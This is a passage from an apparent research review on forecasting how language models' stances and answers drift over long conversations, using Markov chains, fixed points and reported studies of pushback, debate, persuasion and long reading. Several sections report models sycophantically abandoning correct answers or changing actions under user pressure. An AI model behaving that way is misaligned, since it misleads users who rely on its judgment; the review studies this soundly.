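If α is constant and below 1, each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point in log-odds by exactly α, as the first version's appendix proves. The main text of that version makes the stronger claim that each step shrinks the KL divergence from the fixed point to at most α² of its previous value. This is approximately true close to the fixed point but can be badly wrong far from it.

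Suppose the evidence is balanced, so the fixed point is 50 per cent, and a model with an α of 0.75 starts with log-odds of 20.

| Steps | Log-odds | Probability | KL divergence | Limit according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 15 | 99.99997% | 0.693 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 99.1% | 0.644 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 75.5% | 0.137 | 0.002 |

The theorem fails at the first step. The KL divergence from an even split cannot exceed 0.693, so it barely changes while the model moves from extreme certainty to ordinary certainty. The appendix proves only that the divergence eventually falls at the stated rate, and that weaker claim is correct.

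The early movement is also hard to see in percentages. For the first five steps, the model would appear to hold a firm belief, unaffected by the messages, but over the next five its probability would drop by more than 23 points. A forecaster who tested only a few steps might conclude that the model's stance would never change.

### The same model can settle or keep moving

Whether a model's outputs reach a fixed point depends on both the model and the kind of update. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave a model its own last output as the next input. When told to paraphrase the text, the model produced outputs that became more alike and gathered around a stable meaning. When told to negate the text, the same model produced no stable group of outputs. The outputs also did not alternate regularly between a claim and its opposite,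 as they would under perfect negation. That pattern would have been easy to forecast even though it never settles. The experiment measured the similarity of whole texts, so it does not show how a stance on a particular question would change.

Other prompts can also change how a sequence develops. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), models debated policy questions over three rounds and privately rated their own chance of winning after each speech. In debates between different models, the average rating rose from 72.9 per cent to 77.7 and then 83.3, although it should have been 50 because the two sides' chances should add up to 100.

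When each model debated a copy of itself, the models' average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1 to 69.1 and then 75.2 per cent. The second rise was larger than the first in log-odds, so confidence showed no sign of settling. When Prasad and Nguyen also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, the average rose from 50.0 to 55.8 and then 57.1, and the last rise was not statistically significant. Three ratings are too few to show whether confidence would grow without limit or settle, and each round brought new arguments. But a forecaster who used the growth under the first prompt to predict growth under the second would have overestimated it.

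### Drift from a reference model

*Drift No More?* looks for a fixed point in how far a model's behaviour departs from that of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. At each of eight turns, the researchers gave both models the same conversation and calculated the KL divergence between their token probabilities. They describe the change from turn to turn with a recurrence:

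next divergence = present divergence + systematic change + noise − effect of reminders

If the systematic change is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, it averages zero at some level in between, which the researchers call the equilibrium. They estimated the equilibrium by fitting a straight line that predicts the change in divergence from the current divergence and finding where the predicted change is zero. They did this with and without reminders that restated the original instructions.

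| Model | Slope, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | Slope, reminders | Equilibrium, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |

Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for the smaller LLaMA model but raised it slightly for the larger one. The reminders had a more consistent effect in the second task, where three models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. Another model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their profile and goal on a scale from 1 to 5. With reminders, its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

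A single reminder may not change the equilibrium. In a process that returns to a fixed point, the effect of any one disturbance fades, and only a repeated or lasting influence moves the fixed point itself. A reminder could have a lasting influence because it stays in the context, but the researchers found that drift sometimes resumed in later turns.

Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also a limited guide to stance, because it could stay constant if a model and GPT-4.1 both changed their view in the same way. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be zero, so its estimated equilibrium of 1.8 gives some idea of the noise in the measure.

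### Why a negative slope does not prove a restoring force

*Drift No More?* interprets the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls the divergence towards the equilibrium. But the divergence would get closer to the equilibrium each turn only if the slope were between −2 and 0. At −1, the model is expected to return to the equilibrium in one turn, and below −2 it overshoots by more than its original distance. At LLaMA-3.1-8B's slope of −2.44, a model 1 point above the equilibrium would be 1.44 points below it on the next turn and about 2.1 above it on the one after. Taken literally, the line behind the figure of 17.6 predicts that these swings grow instead of settling.

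Even a slope near −1 can arise without any restoring force. Suppose the divergence at each turn is 15 plus random noise that is independent of earlier turns. A value of 20 will usually be followed by a lower one because most values are lower than 20. The expected next value is always 15, so each extra point of current divergence lowers the expected change by one point, which gives a slope of −1.

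Medical researchers have had a similar debate about whether patients' first scores after a stroke predict how much they will recover. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows algebraically that predicting the change from the first score gives the same information as predicting the later score from it, because the slope for the change is always the slope for the later score minus 1. When the two scores are unrelated, the slope for the later score is 0 and the slope for the change is −1. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) points out that if unrelated scores also have equal variance, the first score and the change correlate at about −0.71.

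The results in *Drift No More?* look similar. Four of the six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. A correlation of −0.71 means a line explains about half the variance, and the six fitted lines explain 53 per cent on average. Eight turns contain seven changes, so each line is fitted to just seven points.

If the divergence were constant apart from independent noise, it would be easy to forecast, because the average would be the best prediction for every later turn. But steady growth can look the same in a short, noisy series. Suppose the true divergence rises by half a point every turn without limit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, which is similar to the unexplained variation in several of these fits. Over seven changes, the expected slope would still be close to −1, and the fitted line would give an equilibrium near the middle of the observed values, although none exists.

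Measurement error produces the same illusion. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs found the largest drops in pressure among patients with the highest initial readings. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the pattern disappeared under more appropriate analyses.

A better test would push the model away from its usual behaviour and see whether it returns. Researchers could write earlier replies that start some conversations at a divergence of 5 and others at 30, then check whether the gap between the two groups shrinks over later turns. When Sinha and colleagues wrote wrong answers into the history of their running-total task, most models did not recover.

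## Predicting later answers from the rate of answer changes

A model that never reaches a fixed point can still be predictable on average. If it keeps changing some of its answers to a large set of questions, the changes from right to wrong may eventually balance the changes from wrong to right, so that its accuracy stays constant. A forecaster can calculate that accuracy from the rates of these two kinds of change, without knowing anything about the beliefs behind the answers.

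### How accuracy settles

The calculation treats the answers as a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The two states are "right" and "wrong". Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and a user responds to every answer with "Are you sure?" Each time, 15 per cent of the right answers turn wrong and 5 per cent of the wrong ones turn right. Out of 100 answers, 68 of the 80 right ones stay right after the first challenge and one of the 20 wrong ones turns right, so accuracy falls to 69 per cent. It falls to 60 per cent after the second challenge and approaches 25 per cent in the long run.

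When 25 of every 100 answers are right, the model changes 15 per cent of them to wrong answers and corrects 5 per cent of the 75 wrong ones. Both come to 3.75, so the share of right answers stays the same. This split is the chain's *stationary distribution*, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. However, 7.5 in every 100 individual answers still change at each step.

If *w* is the share of right answers that turn wrong at each step, and *c* is the share of wrong answers that turn right, then:

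long-run accuracy = *c* / (*w* + *c*)

Each step multiplies the distance to that level by 1 − *w* − *c*, which is 0.8 in the example. The starting accuracy does not affect the long-run level. A model that began with 10 per cent of its answers right would rise to 13 per cent after one step, and would also end at 25 per cent.

| Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected at each step | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Long run |
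|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | 80% | 69% | 60% | 43% | 31% | 26% | 25% |
| 1.5% and 0.5% | 80% | 79% | 78% | 75% | 70% | 62% | 25% |

Both chains end at 25 per cent because long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two rates. But that ratio is hard to measure when changes are rare. If the second chain corrected 1 per cent of wrong answers at each step instead of 0.5, its accuracy after one step would be 79.0 per cent instead of 78.9, but its long-run accuracy would be 40 per cent instead of 25.

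### Nine follow-ups without new evidence

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, applied this calculation to real conversations. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, they sent it one follow-up nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The first two contain no evidence, so if the model's beliefs formed a martingale, they would not move in a predictable direction in response.

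The main models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano. The questions came from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), MathQA (mathematical word problems), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions), and GlobalOpinionsQA (survey questions about opinions). The table shows accuracy on MathQA, where the models had to reply with a single letter and could not write out any reasoning first.

| Model and follow-up | First answer | Lowest in ten turns | Calculated long run |
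|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, "Think again" | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemini, "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini, "You are wrong" | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT, "Think again" | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT, "Are you sure?" | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT, "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |

The average long-run loss was 12.0 percentage points for Gemini and 6.6 for GPT-4.1-nano. As a control, the researchers asked Gemini 500 of the questions repeatedly without any follow-up, and its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. This suggests that the follow-ups, rather than the repetition, caused most of the loss. When each follow-up also reworded the question, Gemini's average long-run loss fell to about 4 points. In a smaller test that combined "You are wrong" with reworded questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 50.0 per cent within six turns.

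On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about 2 points from around 10 per cent. This gain doesn't necessarily mean the follow-ups improved its reasoning, because when nine answers in ten are wrong, even random switching can correct more answers than it makes wrong.

### What the fitted rates can forecast

To test the chain, He and colleagues counted answer changes on 80 per cent of the questions. They then predicted accuracy on the other 20 per cent, using only the accuracy of the first answers to those questions. With "Think again" on MathQA, the prediction for turn 10 was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini. These errors are small compared with the drops in accuracy from the models' first answers to their lowest scores, which were 5.7 and 10.6 points respectively.

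However, the researchers counted answer changes over the whole run, not just after the first follow-up, so their forecast required ten-turn conversations about other questions. Such a forecast is useful to a company that can test a model on a sample of questions and wants to know how it will do on the rest. It does not show that the model's answer at turn 10 could have been predicted from turn 2.

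The long-run figures are less certain than the forecasts for turn 10. Under "Are you sure?", Gemini lost 5 points at its lowest, but the chain predicts an eventual loss of 15.6. If the lowest point came at turn 10, a chain with these figures would close only about 4 per cent of the remaining distance to its long-run level at each step, and would need about 64 steps to come within a point of it. Nobody ran the conversation that far, and the prediction assumes that the rates of answer changes stay constant.

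The results under "You are wrong" cast some doubt on that assumption. If the two rates add up to less than 1, accuracy should fall toward its long-run level without crossing it. But GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell to 19.1 per cent, below its calculated long-run level of 21.8 per cent. Either the rates changed during the run, or the model switched answers so often that its accuracy overshot that level. A two-state chain also misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

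### Why a good average does not predict single answers

Suppose that each question has two possible answers. On half of the questions, the model never changes its answer. On the other half, it has a 40 per cent chance of switching at each step. After one step, it still gives its first answer on 80 per cent of the questions.

A forecaster who sees only the overall rate of change might assume that every answer has a 20 per cent chance of switching at each step. After two steps, 64 per cent of the answers would never have switched and 4 per cent would have switched twice, so the model would give its first answer to 68 per cent of the questions, falling to 50 per cent in the long run. The true figures are 76 and 75 per cent, because half of the answers never change and only the other half approaches an even split.

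Counting changes over the whole run forecasts the average much better. Over nine steps, the model leaves its first answer at an average rate of 14.5 per cent, because this rate includes the stable questions at every step. It returns from the other answer at a rate of 40 per cent, because only unstable questions ever reach that answer.

| Steps | True share with first answer | Chain with a 20% switching rate | Chain fitted to all nine steps |
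|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 53.9% | 73.9% |
| 9 | 75.0% | 50.5% | 73.4% |

The fitted chain's forecast of the final average is off by only 1.6 points, although the chain doesn't describe any question in the set. Its forecast of 73 per cent is far off for every question, because the true chance is either 100 per cent or about 50 per cent. A close match at turn 10, such as the one He and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that individual answers follow the chain.

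Their scores for individual predictions vary widely. They used log loss, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and about 0.69 for one that always gives even odds. The loss was 0.11 for Gemini on MathQA under "Are you sure?" and 0.67 for GPT-4.1-nano on the opinion questions under "You are wrong". The second is barely better than always giving even odds, even though the chain closely followed the average on the opinion questions.

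A mixture of stable and unstable questions can also make it look as if past switches affect later ones. In the example, an answer that has just switched must belong to an unstable question, so it has a 40 per cent chance of switching again. An answer that has stayed the same for one step probably belongs to a stable question, so its chance of switching is only 15 per cent. The earlier step helps to predict the next one only because it indicates the kind of question. A forecaster could start to separate the two kinds by asking each question several times.

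Unstable answers may be detectable sooner from the model's internal activity. He and colleagues trained probes on the small model Gemma 3 4B to predict whether its answer would change on the next turn, using equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers. With the prompt "Think again", the probes' score rose from chance (0.50) at the first layer to 0.89 by layer 3. A probe could not score this high if a change depended only on whether the current answer was right. With "You are wrong", the score never rose above 0.58, so the method may fail when the pressure is stronger.

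### Which answers are unstable in newer models

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much stability varies between questions in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of its own judgment. They tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, with reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, a user pushed a particular wrong answer or a position on an open question three times, more directly each time.

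| Type of question | Conversations that ended with the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Even answers of the same type differed in stability. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5 per cent of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5 per cent of the time if they could not. Yang and colleagues used a model's first answers in other conversations to judge which puzzles it could reliably solve, and a forecaster could do the same before any pressure begins.

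A forecast based on the first push alone would have greatly overestimated the number of conversations in which the model gave in. The model ended with the user's answer in 13.2 per cent of conversations. In 84.0 per cent of those, it first gave in after the first push, compared with 9.3 per cent after the second and 6.6 per cent after the third. At least 11 per cent of all conversations therefore contained a concession after the first push. If the model had given in at that rate after each push, about 30 per cent of conversations would have contained a concession by the third push, but only 16.5 per cent did.

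Differences between types of question can't be the only reason. If models were equally likely to concede at each push on every personal choice, and conceded on 77 per cent of them overall, about half of the concessions would come in response to the first push. For every model, the actual share was at least 92 per cent. Either personal choices also differ greatly from each other, or a model becomes firmer after holding its position once, because its refusal is now part of the context. The averages fit either explanation.

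With reasoning at maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped adopting the user's answer on questions with checkable answers, with no cases in 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. The losses that He and colleagues found on mathematics are therefore a poor basis for predicting how current reasoning models behave, and "no change" may be the best forecast for these models on such problems. Reasoning did not eliminate concessions on personal choices, where their share fell from 44.2 to 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 91.0 to 89.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

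### Whether one answer influences the next question

A chain can also describe how a model behaves across different questions in one conversation. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, counting any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They used six datasets and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), and ran 100 conversations for each pairing of a dataset and a model. Each new question was similar in meaning to the one before.

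Persistence was measured as the chance that a behaviour continues plus the chance that its absence continues. This sum is the *trace* of the chain's table of transition probabilities. The trace is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference to the next one, and it reaches its maximum of 2 if the answer never changes.

| Behaviour and dataset | Chance after the behaviour | Chance after its absence | Trace, similar questions | Trace, shuffled questions |
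|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a correct answer | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 1.01 |

The average trace was 1.31 with similar questions and 1.06 with shuffled ones. Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the factor by which each turn multiplies the influence of the starting state. With a factor of 0.31, about 3 per cent of that influence is left after three turns. The factor for refusals on Do-Not-Answer is 0.59, which leaves about 7 per cent after five turns. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four datasets about hallucination and sycophancy.

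Simhi and colleagues interpret the persistence as an effect of the conversation's history that fades when the topic changes. But similar questions would produce some persistence even without that effect. A model that refuses one request for help with a pyramid scheme will probably refuse another, even if it hasn't seen the first. Shuffling removes both the similarity between neighbouring questions and any influence of an earlier answer on a related topic.

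A further test better separates the effect of the previous answer from that of the questions. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question after it had shown the behaviour and after it had not. The traces from this test range from 1.03 to 1.20 and average about 1.10. This average isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.31, because it covers one model and a smaller set of questions. Still, it suggests that the previous answer has a real but modest effect, and that much of the persistence comes from the questions.

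Answers from two and three turns back also helped to predict the next one, though much less than the latest answer did. A Markov chain that uses only the current state therefore leaves out some information. The older answers may influence the next one, or they may be predictive only because the data mix easy and hard questions, which makes older answers informative even when they have no influence.

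### Agreement between two copies of a model

A newer study by some of the same researchers, *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin et al., 2026), tested a chain whose state is whether two models agree or disagree. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them argue about a choice for ten rounds. They analysed only conversations that began in disagreement. The models were Ministral 3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with 9 to 14 billion parameters.

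The researchers fitted the chain to 70 per cent of the scenarios. Its predictions of the share of conversations in agreement at each turn were off by 7.06 points on average. The error was 6.26 points for a chain that also used the state before the current one, and 12.22 points for a forecast of the same share at every turn. The constant forecast is easy to beat because agreement started at zero and rose. The small gain from adding the earlier state is better evidence that the simple chain is adequate for predicting the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results.

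Within single conversations, the models' internal activity was much less regular. Simhi and colleagues used a classifier to measure agreement in this activity, and the measure changed direction at more than half of the turns, although the models' stated choices changed much less often. After a model adopted its partner's position, its internal activity still differed from that of models that had agreed from the start, and the difference shrank over the next three turns. The chain treats new and original agreement as the same state. If models that have just agreed are more likely to change back, the chain will overestimate how many of them still agree on the next turn.

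### Passing on nothing but the stance

In all these conversations, the model could read the earlier exchanges, so the right chain might need a much longer memory. An experiment can prevent this by passing only the current stance label to a fresh call. For a given question, model and prompt, the next label can then depend only on the current one, which makes the process a Markov chain by design.

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured one step of such a process. They used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". In one call, they gave a model a proposition and a stance, and it wrote an argument of at most 100 words. In a second call, they gave a model the argument without the assigned stance, and it chose which of the five stances the argument expressed. They repeated this 100 times for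 each combination of proposition and stance. This gave a five-by-five matrix for each proposition, showing the chance of moving from each assigned stance to each chosen stance.

The table shows the averages for GPT-5.4.

| Assigned stance | Kept | Same side, different strength | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 7.6% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
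| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The "neutral" stance was preserved 70.3 per cent of the time. Averaged over all five stances, GPT-5.4 preserved the stance 59.3 per cent of the time, and none of the nine models tested exceeded 70 per cent with the standard prompts.

Liu and colleagues leave repeated passes to future work, but their matrices let us calculate what would happen if the second call's label became the assigned stance for another pass. According to the averages, a message that starts at "Agree" would have about a 2 per cent chance of being at "Agree" after two passes, an 89 per cent chance of being at "Agree strongly" and a 9 per cent chance of being on the opposite side. The strong stances would rarely change. A message at "Agree strongly" would have a 96 per cent chance of staying there through ten passes, and one at "Disagree strongly" would have an 83 per cent chance.

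The eventual balance between the two sides is much harder to calculate, because it depends on how often a strong stance flips. For "Disagree strongly", that rate is 1.1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Even if the rate were known exactly, flips are so rare that it would take a very large number of passes to reach the balance.

The averages also combine propositions with different survival rates. With an average survival rate of 70.3 per cent, only about 3 per cent of "Neutral" messages should still be neutral after ten passes. But for 37.5 per cent of the propositions, GPT-5.4 kept "Neutral" more than 95 per cent of the time, and at that rate at least 60 per cent of messages would stay neutral through ten passes. At least 22 per cent of all the neutral messages should therefore remain neutral, about seven times as many as the averages predict. The 2 per cent figure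 for "Agree" is too low for the same reason. A forecaster has to calculate survival over repeated passes for each proposition separately, then average the results.

Propositions can differ because the stance may change either when the model writes the argument or when it reads it. For "The use of AI should be abandoned", nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments. When the assigned stance was "Agree", the majority read all 20 arguments as opposing the proposition, so GPT-5.4 had already reversed the stance when writing them. When the assigned stance was "Disagree", the majority identified it correctly in all 20 arguments, but GPT-5.4 read them all as "Disagree strongly".

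More reasoning made the moderate stances far more stable. With medium reasoning effort and an instruction to check its work as an impartial reviewer, GPT-5.4 kept "Agree" 72.2 per cent of the time and "Disagree" 66.6 per cent. "Neutral" became less stable, at 60.7 per cent. Answers would still drift towards the extremes, but more slowly, and forecasting them would require a new transition matrix for each reasoning setting.

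People who use a model to write and summarise messages usually forward the text as well as the stance. The chain of labels would then no longer be memoryless, because two arguments labelled "Agree" can differ in how cautious they are, and one may influence the next model more than the other.

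## How stances change over long conversations and long reading

Geng and colleagues measured how far stances move when a model can read everything in the conversation so far. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and asked the question again.

Two of the four tasks were conversations between models from different families. In the *debate* task, each model argued for its own side. In the *persuasion* task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a single technique, such as citing facts, appealing to values or evoking empathy. These tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to answer. The other two tasks had no opponent. In the *reading* task, a model read and summarised up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In the *research* task, it searched the web for such material. Half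 of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive, and the questions covered 51 political issues.

The table shows the percentage of stated choices that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column is for arguments based on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
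| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Research changed stated choices less than reading did, probably because the research system put short excerpts and summaries into the context instead of whole books.

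Changes in stated choices and changes in actions have no fixed ratio. In debate, GPT-5 changed more of its stated choices than its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. Which technique persuaded GPT-5 most depended on the measure. Facts changed more of its choices than appeals to values did (72.7 against 60.8 per cent), but appeals to values moved its rating further on the scale from 0 to 100 (35.6 points against 29.4). The technique made no significant difference to actions.

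Some of these answers would have changed without any task. A model that picks "support" 90 per cent of the time will give different answers 18 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice, which is about how often Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed after reading. For the conversations, Geng and colleagues chose safety requests on which two models disagreed, which probably favours unstable answers. The figures for actions also depend on GPT-5-mini, which classified the position each action implied. If it misclassified one action in twenty at random, the figures would show a change in nearly 10 per cent of cases where nothing had changed. All six models date from 2025.

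### What an early measurement predicts

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated choices changed early and then levelled off, while the share of changed actions kept growing. A two-round test would therefore roughly predict the models' stated choices after ten rounds, but would underestimate the change in their actions. Actions may have a higher threshold than stated choices, so a rising rating changes the choice first and the action later.

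When models read long texts, how well an early test predicted their final stance depended on the text. Geng and colleagues gave four models the first 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of four works that had already produced visible shifts. For the two conservative works, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and *The Conservative Mind*, longer excerpts generally changed more answers. For the two progressive works, *Development as Freedom* and *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, any shift usually came early, and a model that had not shifted by then generally did not shift later.

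The models' starting positions may explain the difference. GPT-5 began with the conservative answer on only about a fifth of the questions, so a progressive book had few answers left to change, while a conservative book had many. If so, we could use a model's starting answers to predict which texts will have an effect that grows with length.

Another experiment shows that adding the effects of a long text's parts can badly mispredict the effect of the whole. It used three conservative works and ten questions on which Grok 4 changed its answer in 90.0 per cent of cases after reading the full text. The rate was the same when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, and when they showed the model only those sentences. Adding the two effects would predict changes in 180 per cent of cases. Geng and colleagues concluded that the shifts came from the general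 framing of the text and not from particular relevant passages. For Grok 4 and these conservative works, it seems more accurate to say that either the 200 sentences or the rest of the text was enough to produce the full effect.

How well early results predict later ones also depends on whether the pressure adapts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged texts, for example as safe or unsafe, and then faced ten turns of pressure to reverse its verdicts.

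| Pressure at each turn | Verdicts kept after one turn | Later turns |
|---|---|---|
| The same mild doubt, counterargument or appeal to an expert | about 80% | almost no further change after turn 2 |
| The same claim that three independent reviewers disagree | about 73% | levels off around turn 4 |
| New arguments from a second model that reads the replies | about 80% | falls every turn, to about 50% after turn 10 |

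Mild doubt and adaptive argument had about the same effect after one turn but very different effects after ten. Neither obvious forecast would have worked for adaptive argument. If nothing changed after the first turn, 80 per cent of the verdicts would survive all ten, and if each turn overturned one fifth of the remaining verdicts, 11 per cent would.

### Change without any discussion

A before-and-after comparison attributes every change between the two measurements to whatever happened in between. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, show how misleading this can be. They gave ten copies of a model different one-sentence personas, such as a rural mechanic or an early buyer of electric cars, with opinions on subsidies for electric cars spread evenly from −0.8 to +0.8. In each of 20 rounds, every copy read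 the previous round's statements, wrote its own, and then answered six survey questions. In a control condition, the copies answered the survey 20 times without reading or writing statements, but could still see their own recent answers.

The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the ten opinions, which started at 0.47. The last two columns compare two forecasts of the discussions.

| Model | Spread after discussion | Spread without discussion | Error of "no change" | Error of fitted rule |
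|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.260 | 0.195 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.264 | 0.235 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.342 | 0.140 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.353 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.375 | 0.121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.446 | 0.144 |

Copies of Claude Opus 5 reached near-agreement when they talked to each other, and they converged just as much when they had no contact. Copies of GPT-4.1 moved closer together with discussion but further apart without it. Disagreement among copies of Claude Sonnet 5 shrank less with discussion than without it. Without the no-discussion control, talking would appear to have made the copies of each of the six models more alike.

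Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted several simple rules to the changes in opinion from one round to the next, then ran the best rule forward from the starting opinions alone. This is close to the kind of forecast needed to predict a final stance from single steps. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the best rule averages each copy's opinion with those of the group and keeps pulling it back towards its starting value. A pull towards one common value usually fitted better for Gemini 3.7 Flash, as did a pull towards the extremes for Claude Sonnet 5.

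Errors grew when the rules ran without correction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the typical error was 0.059 when the rule predicted only the next round and 0.121 when it started from the initial opinions. The larger error was still 68 per cent lower than the error from predicting no change. For Claude Sonnet 5, the error was only 11 per cent lower. These figures somewhat overstate the rules' accuracy, because the researchers fitted each rule to the same discussions they tested it on. When they changed the topic to a four-day working week, the ranking of the models by final spread stayed similar, but the best rule changed for two of them.

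### Whether a model's talks with itself predict its talks with others

Testing every pair of models takes many runs, so it would help if a model's conversations with a copy of itself could be used to predict its final stance with other partners. Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates on 20 topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty. They instructed one side to support the proposal and the other to oppose it.

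Ko and Geiping turned every reply into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar wording and meaning, and subtracted the average embedding for the topic. A model's end region is the area covered by its final replies in debates with itself. They call these regions attractors, meaning states a system tends to move towards.

The evidence that the regions are separate is weaker than the name suggests, because they differ on average but overlap a great deal. The main score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score cannot fall below 1, because the distance between the two groups already includes the spread within each. Two models with identical centres and spreads would score 2, and four of the eight models scored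 less than that. On another measure, which runs from −1 to 1, final replies clustered by model more than by topic, but the value was only 0.07.

In debates between two different models, Ko and Geiping measured how far each had moved along the line from its own usual ending (0) to its partner's (1). The averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which had only one partner. The replies also lay off this line by an average of 0.82 of its length, so someone who knew exactly how far a model would move toward its partner could still miss its final reply by about that much.

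Chance alone would produce similar numbers. Three unrelated points with equal spread, in a space with this many dimensions, give a pull of about 0.5 and a distance from the line of about 0.87. A pull near 0.5 is therefore not evidence of attraction. Claude Haiku's low figure is the best sign that a model's conversations with itself are informative about its conversations with others.

In a conversation between two different models, their final replies were also 23.6 per cent closer together than their usual endings. We would expect some of that closeness even if neither model influenced the other's views, because both replies come from the same conversation and refer to the same examples.

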